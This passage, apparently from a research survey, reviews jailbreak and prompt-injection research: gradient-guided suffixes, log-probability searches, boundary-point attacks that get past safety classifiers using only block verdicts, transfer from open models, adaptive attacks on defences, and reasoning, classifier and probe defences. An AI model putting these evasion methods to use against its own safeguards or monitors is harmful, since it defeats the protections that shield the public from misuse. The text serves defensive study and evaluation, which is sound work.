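Text makes this harder than the same attack on images. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but there is nothing halfway between two tokens, so the program can only use the gradient to pick replacements that might help, then run the model to check them. Earlier researchers had reported that they couldn't get reliable attacks this way. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them for Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with weak safeguards, and on 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The closest earlier method did equally well on Vicuna but worked on only 35% for Llama. The search is also slow. According to Nasr and colleagues,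 the original version evaluates about 256,000 candidates to produce one short suffix. They still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable.

Token probabilities give an attacker less information than gradients, but they show progress that isn't visible in the text of the answers. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the probability of a compliant opening from 0.001% to 0.01%. An attacker who sees only the answers would get refusals in both cases, and would need tens of thousands of samples to notice the difference. With access to log probabilities, the attacker would see a rise of 2.3 after one query.

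In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) built a search on this signal. It makes random changes to part of the prompt and keeps those that make a compliant opening more likely. They tested it on 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as judge. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a handwritten prompt alone never worked. Adding the search raised the ASR to 50%, and starting each search from text that had already worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. On GPT-4o, the search raised the ASR of a prompt written for that model from 72% to 100%. OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for only the most likely tokens, and these varied between identical queries, but this only made the search less efficient. GPT-6 Astra returns no log probabilities, so an attacker can't run this search on it directly.

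Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked R2D2, a model trained to resist gradient-based suffixes. The method that worked on Llama had a success rate of only 12% on R2D2. They then changed the structure of the prompt, which R2D2's training had not covered, and the success rate rose to 100%. If they had stopped after the first method, they would have rated R2D2 as one of the safest models in the study.

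### Refusals and bare blocks

Most users see only text, but even a refusal can help an attacker. It may show that the model misinterpreted the request, or which part triggered the refusal, and it sometimes comes with a partial answer. A person or a language model can use these clues to rewrite the request. In one of Nasr and colleagues' attacks, an attacking model was given earlier attempts and the responses to them, and a separate model rated each attempt from 1 to 10. They added the ratings because the search is almost random when near misses and hopeless attempts are both recorded simply as failures.

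A block with no explanation seems to leave the attacker in that position. The more predictable a yes-or-no verdict is, the less it can reveal. If a classifier blocks 99.9% of an attacker's attempts, each verdict carries at most about 0.011 bits of information. If it blocks half of them, a verdict can carry a full bit, nearly 90 times as much. An attacker therefore learns most from inputs that the classifier is about equally likely to block or allow.

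In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute put this into practice. Their program tests small changes to an attack on easier inputs, which the classifier might either block or allow, and gradually works towards the real request. With only one bit of feedback per query, it got past the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against biological misuse in November 2025. The resulting text also worked on questions the program had not used in the search.

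The search took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's, and many of them triggered flags. The researchers' accounts were exempt from bans, but a ban would probably have stopped an ordinary customer much earlier. The researchers also used a human-found jailbreak to get past the main models' refusals, so the automated search defeated only the classifiers. Hiding everything except the verdict made the search far longer, but the verdict alone still gave it enough information to succeed.

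### Alignment towards the attacker's goal

All of these searches push a model's output towards whatever the attacker scores highly, much as safety tuning pushes it towards what the developer scores highly. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as versions of one optimization problem. Inference-time alignment normally means improving the output of a fixed model while it runs, for instance by generating several answers and keeping the one that a scoring model rates highest. An attacker can do the same with a score that rewards harmful answers.

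At its optimum, safety tuning divides the odds of a harmful answer by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is how far the answer scores below a refusal and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty described earlier. If the untuned model was as likely to give the harmful answer as to refuse, an attacker who simply draws samples and keeps the most harmful one needs roughly

$$N \approx e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

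of them to get it back, so doubling the gap squares the number. A search for better prompts avoids some of this cost, because it changes the odds themselves before any sampling begins.

Beetham and colleagues use the framework to define a Safety-Net, a measure of a model's vulnerability based on the gap between the safe and unsafe objectives. They prove that their best-of-N attack approaches an optimal jailbreak as computation grows. In their tests, the attack ran 10 to 100 times faster than earlier suffix attacks, with competitive success rates, and produced natural-sounding prompts that are harder to detect. The theory makes it less surprising that simple selection works so well, but a provider can't use it to determine whether a particular attacker has enough computation to succeed.

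### Why prompts transfer between models

An attacker can avoid most of the limits on feedback by searching on an open-weight model, where failed attempts stay on a private machine, and sending only the finished prompt to a closed model. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on the open model families Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried them on commercial models with 388 new requests. The share of requests for which at least one suffix worked was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on Google's PaLM 2, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

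They suggest that the high rates on OpenAI's models may reflect Vicuna's training data, which included ChatGPT's answers. A model that learns from another's output may also pick up some of its weaknesses. More generally, models trained on similar text can process an input in similar ways, even when their weights and vocabularies differ. This explanation is plausible but largely untested, since the commercial models also differed in many other ways.

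Optimizing a suffix for too long can make it transfer less well. In one of Zou and colleagues' runs, success against closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, even though the suffix kept improving on the open models. The later changes probably fit the suffix to peculiarities of the open models.

Transfer is also hard to predict. Andriushchenko and colleagues had no token probabilities for Claude, so they sent it prompts optimized on GPT-4. These worked on 100% of requests to Claude 3 Sonnet but on none to Claude 3 Opus, a model from the same family. An attacker needs only a few queries to find out whether a prompt transfers, whereas a developer would have to guess which open models attackers will use.

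### When the attacker is a language model

When a language model rewrites the prompts, its ability matters as well as the feedback it gets. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The attackers were 22 open models that the researchers had fine-tuned to stop refusing, since safety-tuned models often decline to write jailbreaks. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For each pair, they ran up to four published attacks that imitate human persuasion, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and kept the result of the most successful attack.

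They measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target scores $t$, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

and the fitted success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\log\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = k\,\delta + b$$

The median curve across targets has $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$, which predicts an ASR of about 31% when the two models are equally capable. Against a target that scores 62%, an attacker that scores 40% would succeed on about 9% of requests, and one that scores 80% would succeed on about 68%. A deployed model with fixed weights therefore becomes easier to attack as better open models appear.

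The same curve also predicts how often human attackers would succeed. Panfilov and colleagues represent a human attacker by a score of 89.8%. The predicted success rate is 11% against a target that scores 95% and 0.7% against one that scores 99%. Both predictions depend heavily on the scale, on which a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 68%. A few faulty test questions near the top could therefore shift the predictions considerably.

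Capability itself may not protect the target. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have put more work into safety, which the researchers could not measure. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, perhaps because some tended to refuse too much and one seems to have been trained against attacks. The researchers left all four out of the median curve. However, a curve fitted only to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models predicted the results for closed reasoning models fairly well.

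The forecast applies only to attacks that work by persuasion. Wei and colleagues' encoded requests worked better on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 because the stronger model could read them, and a gradient-guided search doesn't rely on persuasion. People also carry what they learn from one request to the next, which the four attacks did not. The attacker's general knowledge may matter less than its understanding of people, since success correlated more strongly with scores on subjects such as psychology than on science and engineering.

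AI agents can now devise the attack algorithms themselves, and those in *Claudini* (2026) produced methods that outperformed more than 30 earlier ones.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers of a new defence often test it on a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

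Only two of the 12 defences were aimed mainly at jailbreaks. One added an optimized safety prompt, and an attacking model trained by trial and error got past it 98% of the time. The other was circuit breaking, and the same kind of attacker reached a 100% success rate against it. Best-of-N jailbreaking, which changes prompts at random, had reached 52% against a Llama model with circuit breaking. The two tests of circuit breaking differ in several ways, including the attacker's access to token probabilities in the later one, but one would expect a higher success rate from an attacker that learns.

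The other ten defences were against prompt injection. The following results, for some of these defences on two models, compare a fixed attack with an adaptive search of up to 800 queries:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
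| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

GPT-5 Mini was vulnerable to adaptive attacks, although it appeared perfectly safe against the fixed attack with or without a defence. Some defences helped a little against the adaptive attacks. PIGuard helped most on Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

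The search succeeded even more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. Against MELON on a Llama model, its success rate rose from 76% to 95%. Nasr and colleagues argue that tests should assume an informed attacker, as is long-standing practice in computer security, because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the details get out.

They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. People and the automated search attacked the same systems in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because many of them attacked each system and the search had only one run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

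A low success rate on a fixed list of attacks therefore gives developers little evidence of how a model will handle a new one. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached the same conclusion a year earlier, after finding that no single method worked on every model. *Claudini* proposes automated searches for new attacks as the minimum standard for testing a defence. People need to check the results, because these searches can also learn to fool the judge. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo the phrase but gave no evidence about the defence.

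Even if a defence withstands a strong adaptive attack, another attack may still break it. A successful attack may not settle whether a defence is worth having, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample resources and tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. In the successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. An unmonitored attacker could easily send that many queries in either case, but a provider that suspends accounts after twenty suspicious requests would stop many more attacks on the defended system than on the undefended one.

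## Whether longer reasoning protects a model

Attackers can put more computation into a search, and developers can put more into each answer. A reasoning model writes out its working, called its reasoning, before it starts the answer. The weights stay the same, but a setting usually called reasoning effort controls roughly how many tokens the model spends on this. If $z$ is the reasoning, the probability of an answer $y$ to an input $x$ is

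$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z P_\theta(z \mid x)\, P_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

The reasoning $z$ is already in the context when the model starts its answer, so the model can work out what a request means before it writes the opening words that shallow safety tuning relies on. But the attacker's text also affects $z$, so the reasoning can go wrong too.

### Teaching a model the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series reasoning models the text of its safety policies. Earlier methods used written rules only to label or score example answers, so the model had to infer the rules from the examples.

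OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data. It then put the relevant policy in the system prompt, gave the model requests to which the policy applied, and collected its reasoning and answers, so nobody had to write example answers by hand. A scoring model, also given the policy, filtered out the poor examples. OpenAI removed the policy from the prompts before training on the rest, so the model learned to recall the rules in its reasoning. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the scoring model rewarded good answers.

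In one example, o1 received a request in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code. In its reasoning, the model decoded the request, which was for a way to take payments that the police couldn't trace, cited the rule against helping people break the law, and identified the code as a trick. It then refused. Encoded requests had worked on GPT-4 because its safety tuning hadn't covered them. When a model decodes such a request in its reasoning, the plain English version resembles the requests that the tuning did cover.

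OpenAI reports that o1 resisted known jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, while refusing fewer harmless requests. These models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning. Models trained with deliberative alignment, as o1 was, can still behave unsafely, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes this to the base model underneath.

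### What more reasoning prevented

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the reasoning effort of o1-preview and o1-mini without training them against any of the attacks, so as to isolate the effect of reasoning. Most of their tasks had one clearly correct answer. In one, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text written by the attacker. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

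The attacks included many-shot prompts and a language model that revised its attempt after each failure, up to 25 times. The researchers also optimized input vectors, which requires access to the weights, and separately planted instructions in web pages that the model read. In most of these tests, the success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased, provided the attacker's effort stayed fixed. Attacks that used enough optimized vectors still worked well at the highest reasoning levels tested. A little extra reasoning sometimes helped the attacker, because some attacks tried to make the model give seven times the correct answer, and it had to find the correct answer first.

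These tasks are closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking, but Zaremba and colleagues also tried 35 known jailbreaks on 60 harmful requests. They scored each model on the worst tenth of its responses to each request, and scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. Forty human red-teamers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, which the team then tried at the other four.

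| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Jailbreaking the model took roughly twice as much work at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. With only 20 successes per level, chance could easily shift each average by a fifth, so the differences among the three middle levels could be due to chance. Even at the highest level, a skilled person needed only about 23 attempts.

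### Where more reasoning did not help

When the language-model attacker could rewrite harmful requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity about what counts as harmful. The attacker often removed the harmful intent and asked for general information, which OpenAI's policies may allow but the automated judge still counted as harmful. In such cases the model may have applied its rules correctly, and more reasoning would not change the answer.

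They list four conditions for a model to respond safely to an attack: it can separate instructions from other text, rules exist that cover the case, it knows those rules, and it can apply them to unfamiliar inputs. Their results show that reasoning helps with the last. Ambiguity can't explain every failure, though, because the human red-teamers' attacks, which expert judges assessed, still succeeded at every level.

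An attacker can also target the reasoning itself. One many-shot prompt made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack, although the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. A provider can at least detect unusually short reasoning. Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, at every effort setting except the lowest. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model was stuck in unproductive loops, but difficult inputs could also cause both the long reasoning and the failures.

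Other research from 2025 found that long reasoning can weaken a model's refusal. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) showed in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that longer reasoning can also make a model less accurate, using tasks they built for the purpose.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the results are uneven because extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, reasoning gave more protection to already robust models, and differences in model size didn't explain this. If this explanation is right, developers can get more protection from the same amount of reasoning by first training the model on attacked inputs, even briefly.

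### Who can read the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by cutting it off at the limit or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early.

When they looked only at the final answers, the results resembled OpenAI's. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%. It also became better at protecting secrets in its prompt. In both tests, the prompt stated the rule it had to follow. Longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, where the prompt stated no such rule, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length. These were mostly plain requests rather than elaborate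 jailbreaks, so this result provides little evidence about disguised ones.

The results changed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning itself and counted any harmful or secret material in it as a failure, even if the final answer was safe. On harmful requests, robustness fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning grew longer. If every token carries some risk of being harmful, the formula for repeated attempts applies, with tokens in place of attempts. At a risk of 0.01% per token, the chance of at least one harmful token is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. It is doubtful that every token is risky, though, since a model may write nothing harmful once it has settled on refusing. Some of the measured decline is unavoidable, because adding text can't remove a harmful passage that is already there.

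How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who plants instructions in a web page wants to change what the assistant does, so a mention of those instructions in the reasoning may be harmless. Someone who wants dangerous information can copy it from the reasoning. Visible reasoning also gives an attacker the kind of feedback that made searches much shorter in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments. Wang, Tang and colleagues raise both concerns in *More Thinking, Less Talking* and look for ways to train the benefits of safety reasoning into the weights, so the model doesn't have to write out its reasoning.

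OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly hide their models' raw reasoning, but this does not fully protect the models. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that can use tools while it reasons can also do damage before it answers. In a simulation of such tools, Phi-4-reasoning resisted 100% of attacks when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, but about 87% when the limit was 8,000.

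Providers can still benefit from hidden reasoning by monitoring it. Adam Gleave, head of the safety organization FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that jailbroken models usually still state the harmful aim in their reasoning. If he could choose only one defence, he would make the model reason and would monitor the transcript. This defence depends on the reasoning staying readable, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more illegible reasoning in that model than in Opus 4.8.

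### Results from 2026

The same document gives prompt-injection results with reasoning switched on and off. The figures below are the shares of attempts that succeeded without extra safeguards:

| Model and setting | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 17.44% | 6.21% | 17.8% |
| Sonnet 5, reasoning on | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
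| Sonnet 5, reasoning off | 0.29% | 6.04% | 1.01% |
| Opus 5, reasoning on | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Opus 5, reasoning off | 0.41% | 0.39% | 4.30% |

Reasoning more than halved the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding but nearly doubled it in the browser. It made little difference for Opus 5. In every column, attacks succeeded at most a quarter as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8, with reasoning on or off, so changes made before release mattered more than the reasoning setting. These results don't fit well with the idea that robust models gain most from reasoning, although attacks on Opus 5 succeeded so rarely that reasoning had little room to help.

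Reasoning models also differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. In a separate benchmark of prompt injections, Anthropic found that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol, both with reasoning on. More attempts still raise an attacker's chance of success against a reasoning model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface with reasoning on, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

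Cisco's tests of Grok 4.1 Fast provide the most direct comparison of jailbreak success with and without reasoning. Turning reasoning on cut the success rate by nearly a third for single prompts and by about half for multi-turn attacks, but more than 40% of multi-turn attacks still succeeded.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful aims. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's responses. Reasoning that decodes a request before answering would explain this pattern, but so would better safety tuning.

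### Who gains and who pays

Extra reasoning helps the defender most when an attack depends on a disguise the model can detect, the rules clearly forbid the request, and the attacker can't see the reasoning. It helps the attacker when they can read the reasoning, or when the model has already stopped refusing. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) measured how much 28 jailbreaks reduced Claude models' scores on five benchmarks. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1%, but Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7%. Opus is also the more capable model, so effort may not account for the whole difference. Either way, an attacker who gets past the refusal can have the model reason at length about the harmful task.

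Longer reasoning raises the cost of every request, including those from honest customers. Suppose that users pay by the token, reasoning makes up nearly all of the bill, and ten times as much reasoning halves an attacker's chance of success per attempt. The attacker then spends about twenty times as much per success, while honest customers spend ten times as much per answer. Under a flat subscription, the provider bears the extra cost. If one request in 10,000 is an attack and the provider adds 1,000 tokens of reasoning to every request, it generates ten million extra tokens for each attack it receives. By contrast, the provider pays training costs once for all users.

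In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings, which cover the vast majority of use, and capability tests at maximum effort. This is cautious if refusals are weakest at low effort. The browser results for Opus 4.8 show that the opposite can happen, so a provider should test refusals at high effort too, especially if callers can choose the setting. Anyone running an open-weight model can cut the reasoning short, as Wu and colleagues did, or write it themselves.

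Zaremba and colleagues suggest using more reasoning where the stakes are high, which would avoid much of the compute needed to reason longer on every request. To do this request by request, a provider needs a way to recognize risky requests without using much compute, such as a small classifier that runs before or alongside the main model.

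## Filters and monitors around the model

A classifier that recognizes risky requests can also block them, which changes what a service does without changing the model's weights. Let $m(x,y)$ be the chance that the provider's filters let through an answer $y$ to an input $x$. The chance that a harmful answer reaches the user is then

$$h_{\text{system}}(x) = \sum_{y \in H} P_\theta(y \mid x)\, m(x,y)$$

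Without filters, $m$ is always 1 and the sum equals $h(x)$, the probability that the model alone gives a harmful answer. When filters are added, the attacker needs an input that gets past both the model's refusals and the filters.

Filters differ in what they read. An input classifier reads the prompt before the model answers. An output classifier reads the answer, usually while the service is still sending it to the user. An exchange classifier reads both the prompt and the answer, and a probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the model's activations. Each produces a score, and the provider sets the threshold for blocking. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate users.

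### Training classifiers on written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first such system from Anthropic. It starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and block. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each rule. Software then varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, while another model generates new attacks. The classifiers are trained on these examples and on harmless conversations from contractors, which help them learn what not to block. If a new danger appears, developers can rewrite the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

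The system's input classifier blocks harmful prompts, including those that define a code for the model to answer in. Its output classifier predicts after every token whether the whole answer will turn out harmful, and the service stops sending text once the score crosses the threshold. A many-shot prompt or an optimized suffix may still overcome the main model's refusals, but the output classifier reads only the answer, which is as recognizably harmful as it would be without the trick.

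Participants in a bug bounty spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) attacking a prototype. They looked for a universal jailbreak that would work on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. Sharma and colleagues think many of the high scores overstate the harm. Some participants reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, and others obtained answers so long that they matched the grading points by volume alone.

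The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers with many more examples of permitted content, this time only for chemical weapons. In automated tests, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers. They increased computation by 23.7%, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. The thousands of hours of red-teaming in the bug bounty tested the prototype, not the version with the low refusal rate.

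Anthropic's summary also mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty, whereas Sharma and colleagues report none. They describe one apparent success but attribute it to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

In a separate test on a sample of prompts from the bounty, 16% succeeded against a model with no safeguards and 14% against a safety-tuned one. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions. The prompts were fixed, so the test does not measure how well each component would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

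### Reading both sides of the exchange

Attackers could evade classifiers that judged prompts and answers separately. They could scatter a harmful request through a long, harmless-looking prompt, or have the model replace the telling words in its answer with innocent ones, so that neither text looked harmful without the other. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt and answer together. This roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities, but needed 50% more computation.

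A lighter classifier placed in front reduced the computation by passing only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. If the lighter classifier uses a third as much computation as the full one and passes on 10% of traffic, the average is $1/3 + 0.1$, or about 43% of the computation needed to run the full classifier every time. A wrong flag at this stage uses some extra computation but does not cause a refusal, so the lighter classifier can make many of them. The final system instead uses a probe for the first stage, which needs almost no computation and passes on 5.5% of traffic. This brings the average down to about 5.5%, an eighth of the previous figure.

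The table compares the systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computation (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
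| Cheap classifier, then full classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is very large, though part of it comes from newer, more efficient classifier models. The improvement in security between the last two systems is much less certain. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, but at the previous system's rate, that many queries would turn up only about 1.7 on average, and one or none nearly half the time. Outside experts had found universal jailbreaks for that earlier system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

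Anthropic describes the final refusal rate as 87% lower than the original system's, which was 0.38% in 2025. The final rate is about a third lower than that of the retrained version of the original design in the table, and both intermediate systems refused less.

### Probes

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations at each token and converts it into a probability of harm:

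$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top a_t + b)$$

Here $a_t$ holds the activations at token $t$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ but not the model's weights. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, over 20,000 times as many.

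The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score an answer while the model is writing it. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe could score the opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a block.

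Google DeepMind has put probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. A short harmful passage barely changes a score averaged over thousands of tokens, so the improved probes use the highest-scoring part of the prompt. The researchers also sent the cases where the probe was uncertain, less than 10% of the total, to a language model. This combination missed fewer attacks than the language model did when it judged every case. The researchers say their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

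Anthropic argues that internal states are much harder for attackers to manipulate than final outputs, but that may depend on what the attacker can test. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trained a probe that blocked 89% of plain harmful requests to Vicuna-7B. It blocked none of the 100 prompts from an automated search that checked every candidate against the probe. On Llama 2, a similar probe blocked 49%. Both models date from 2023, and an outside attacker would not normally see the probe's result separately, but the test shows that reading activations does not by itself make a filter robust.

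### What a small error rate means at scale

A filter that wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless exchanges makes 500 mistakes in every million. Suppose the same traffic also contains ten attacks, and the filter catches 95% of them. It then blocks nine or ten attacks and 500 honest exchanges, so about 98% of its blocks are mistakes. If attacks make up a share $\pi$ of traffic, the filter catches a share $c$ of them, and it wrongly blocks a share $f$ of everything else, the share of blocks that are correct is

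$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}$$

At these error rates, about one exchange in 1,900 would have to be an attack for half the blocks to be correct. A provider therefore can't treat a single flag as good evidence that a customer is an attacker.

Anthropic's 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the final system would have refused during a month of testing on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure includes any attacks the system caught, so the share of harmless exchanges refused may be slightly lower.

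The filters also make more mistakes on some subjects than on others. Sharma and colleagues found a larger rise in refusals on questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If chemistry made up 1% of traffic but received half of the 500 wrong blocks, chemists would have 2.5% of their exchanges blocked, fifty times the average. A filter with a negligible overall refusal rate can therefore still be a serious nuisance to the people who work closest to the forbidden subject.

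### Why layers help less than multiplication suggests

Two filters that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their errors are independent. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, then for miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ the chance that both filters miss the same attack is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2$$

Here $s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$ is the standard deviation of filter $i$'s misses, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. When both miss rates are 10%, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are 0.3, and the joint miss rate is $0.01 + 0.09\rho$. A correlation of 0.43 raises it from 1% to almost 5%.

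Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured a correlation of about this size between two language models that judged whether an AI agent's proposed actions were dangerous. Each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Pairing one of the judges with a set of fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

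Filters that have nothing in common can still make correlated errors, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose a fifth of attacks are hard, and each filter misses half of those and none of the rest. Each filter then misses 10% of all attacks, but both miss a quarter of the hard ones, which is 5% of the total. Yang could not determine how much of the correlation between the judges' errors came from the difficulty of the attacks and how much from similarities between the judges. Either way, testing a filter alone is a poor way to measure its value in a stack. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule set on its own missed 20% fewer attacks, but it caught none that a panel of three judges had missed.

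These results suggest combining filters that work in different ways. In Anthropic's tests, Cunningham and colleagues got better protection from pairing a probe with a separate classifier than from pairing two separate classifiers, whose scores were more strongly correlated.

Yang's tests had no attacker who adapted to the filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated attack against seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, first separately and then together. One safeguard, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3% on its own, and all seven together cut it to 2%. They then removed this classifier to see what the weaker safeguards contributed. For 47% of requests, the attack had succeeded against every one of the remaining six individually, but it succeeded on 57% against the six combined. Against the best of the six alone, it had succeeded on 65%. None of the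 four pairs they tested did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair.

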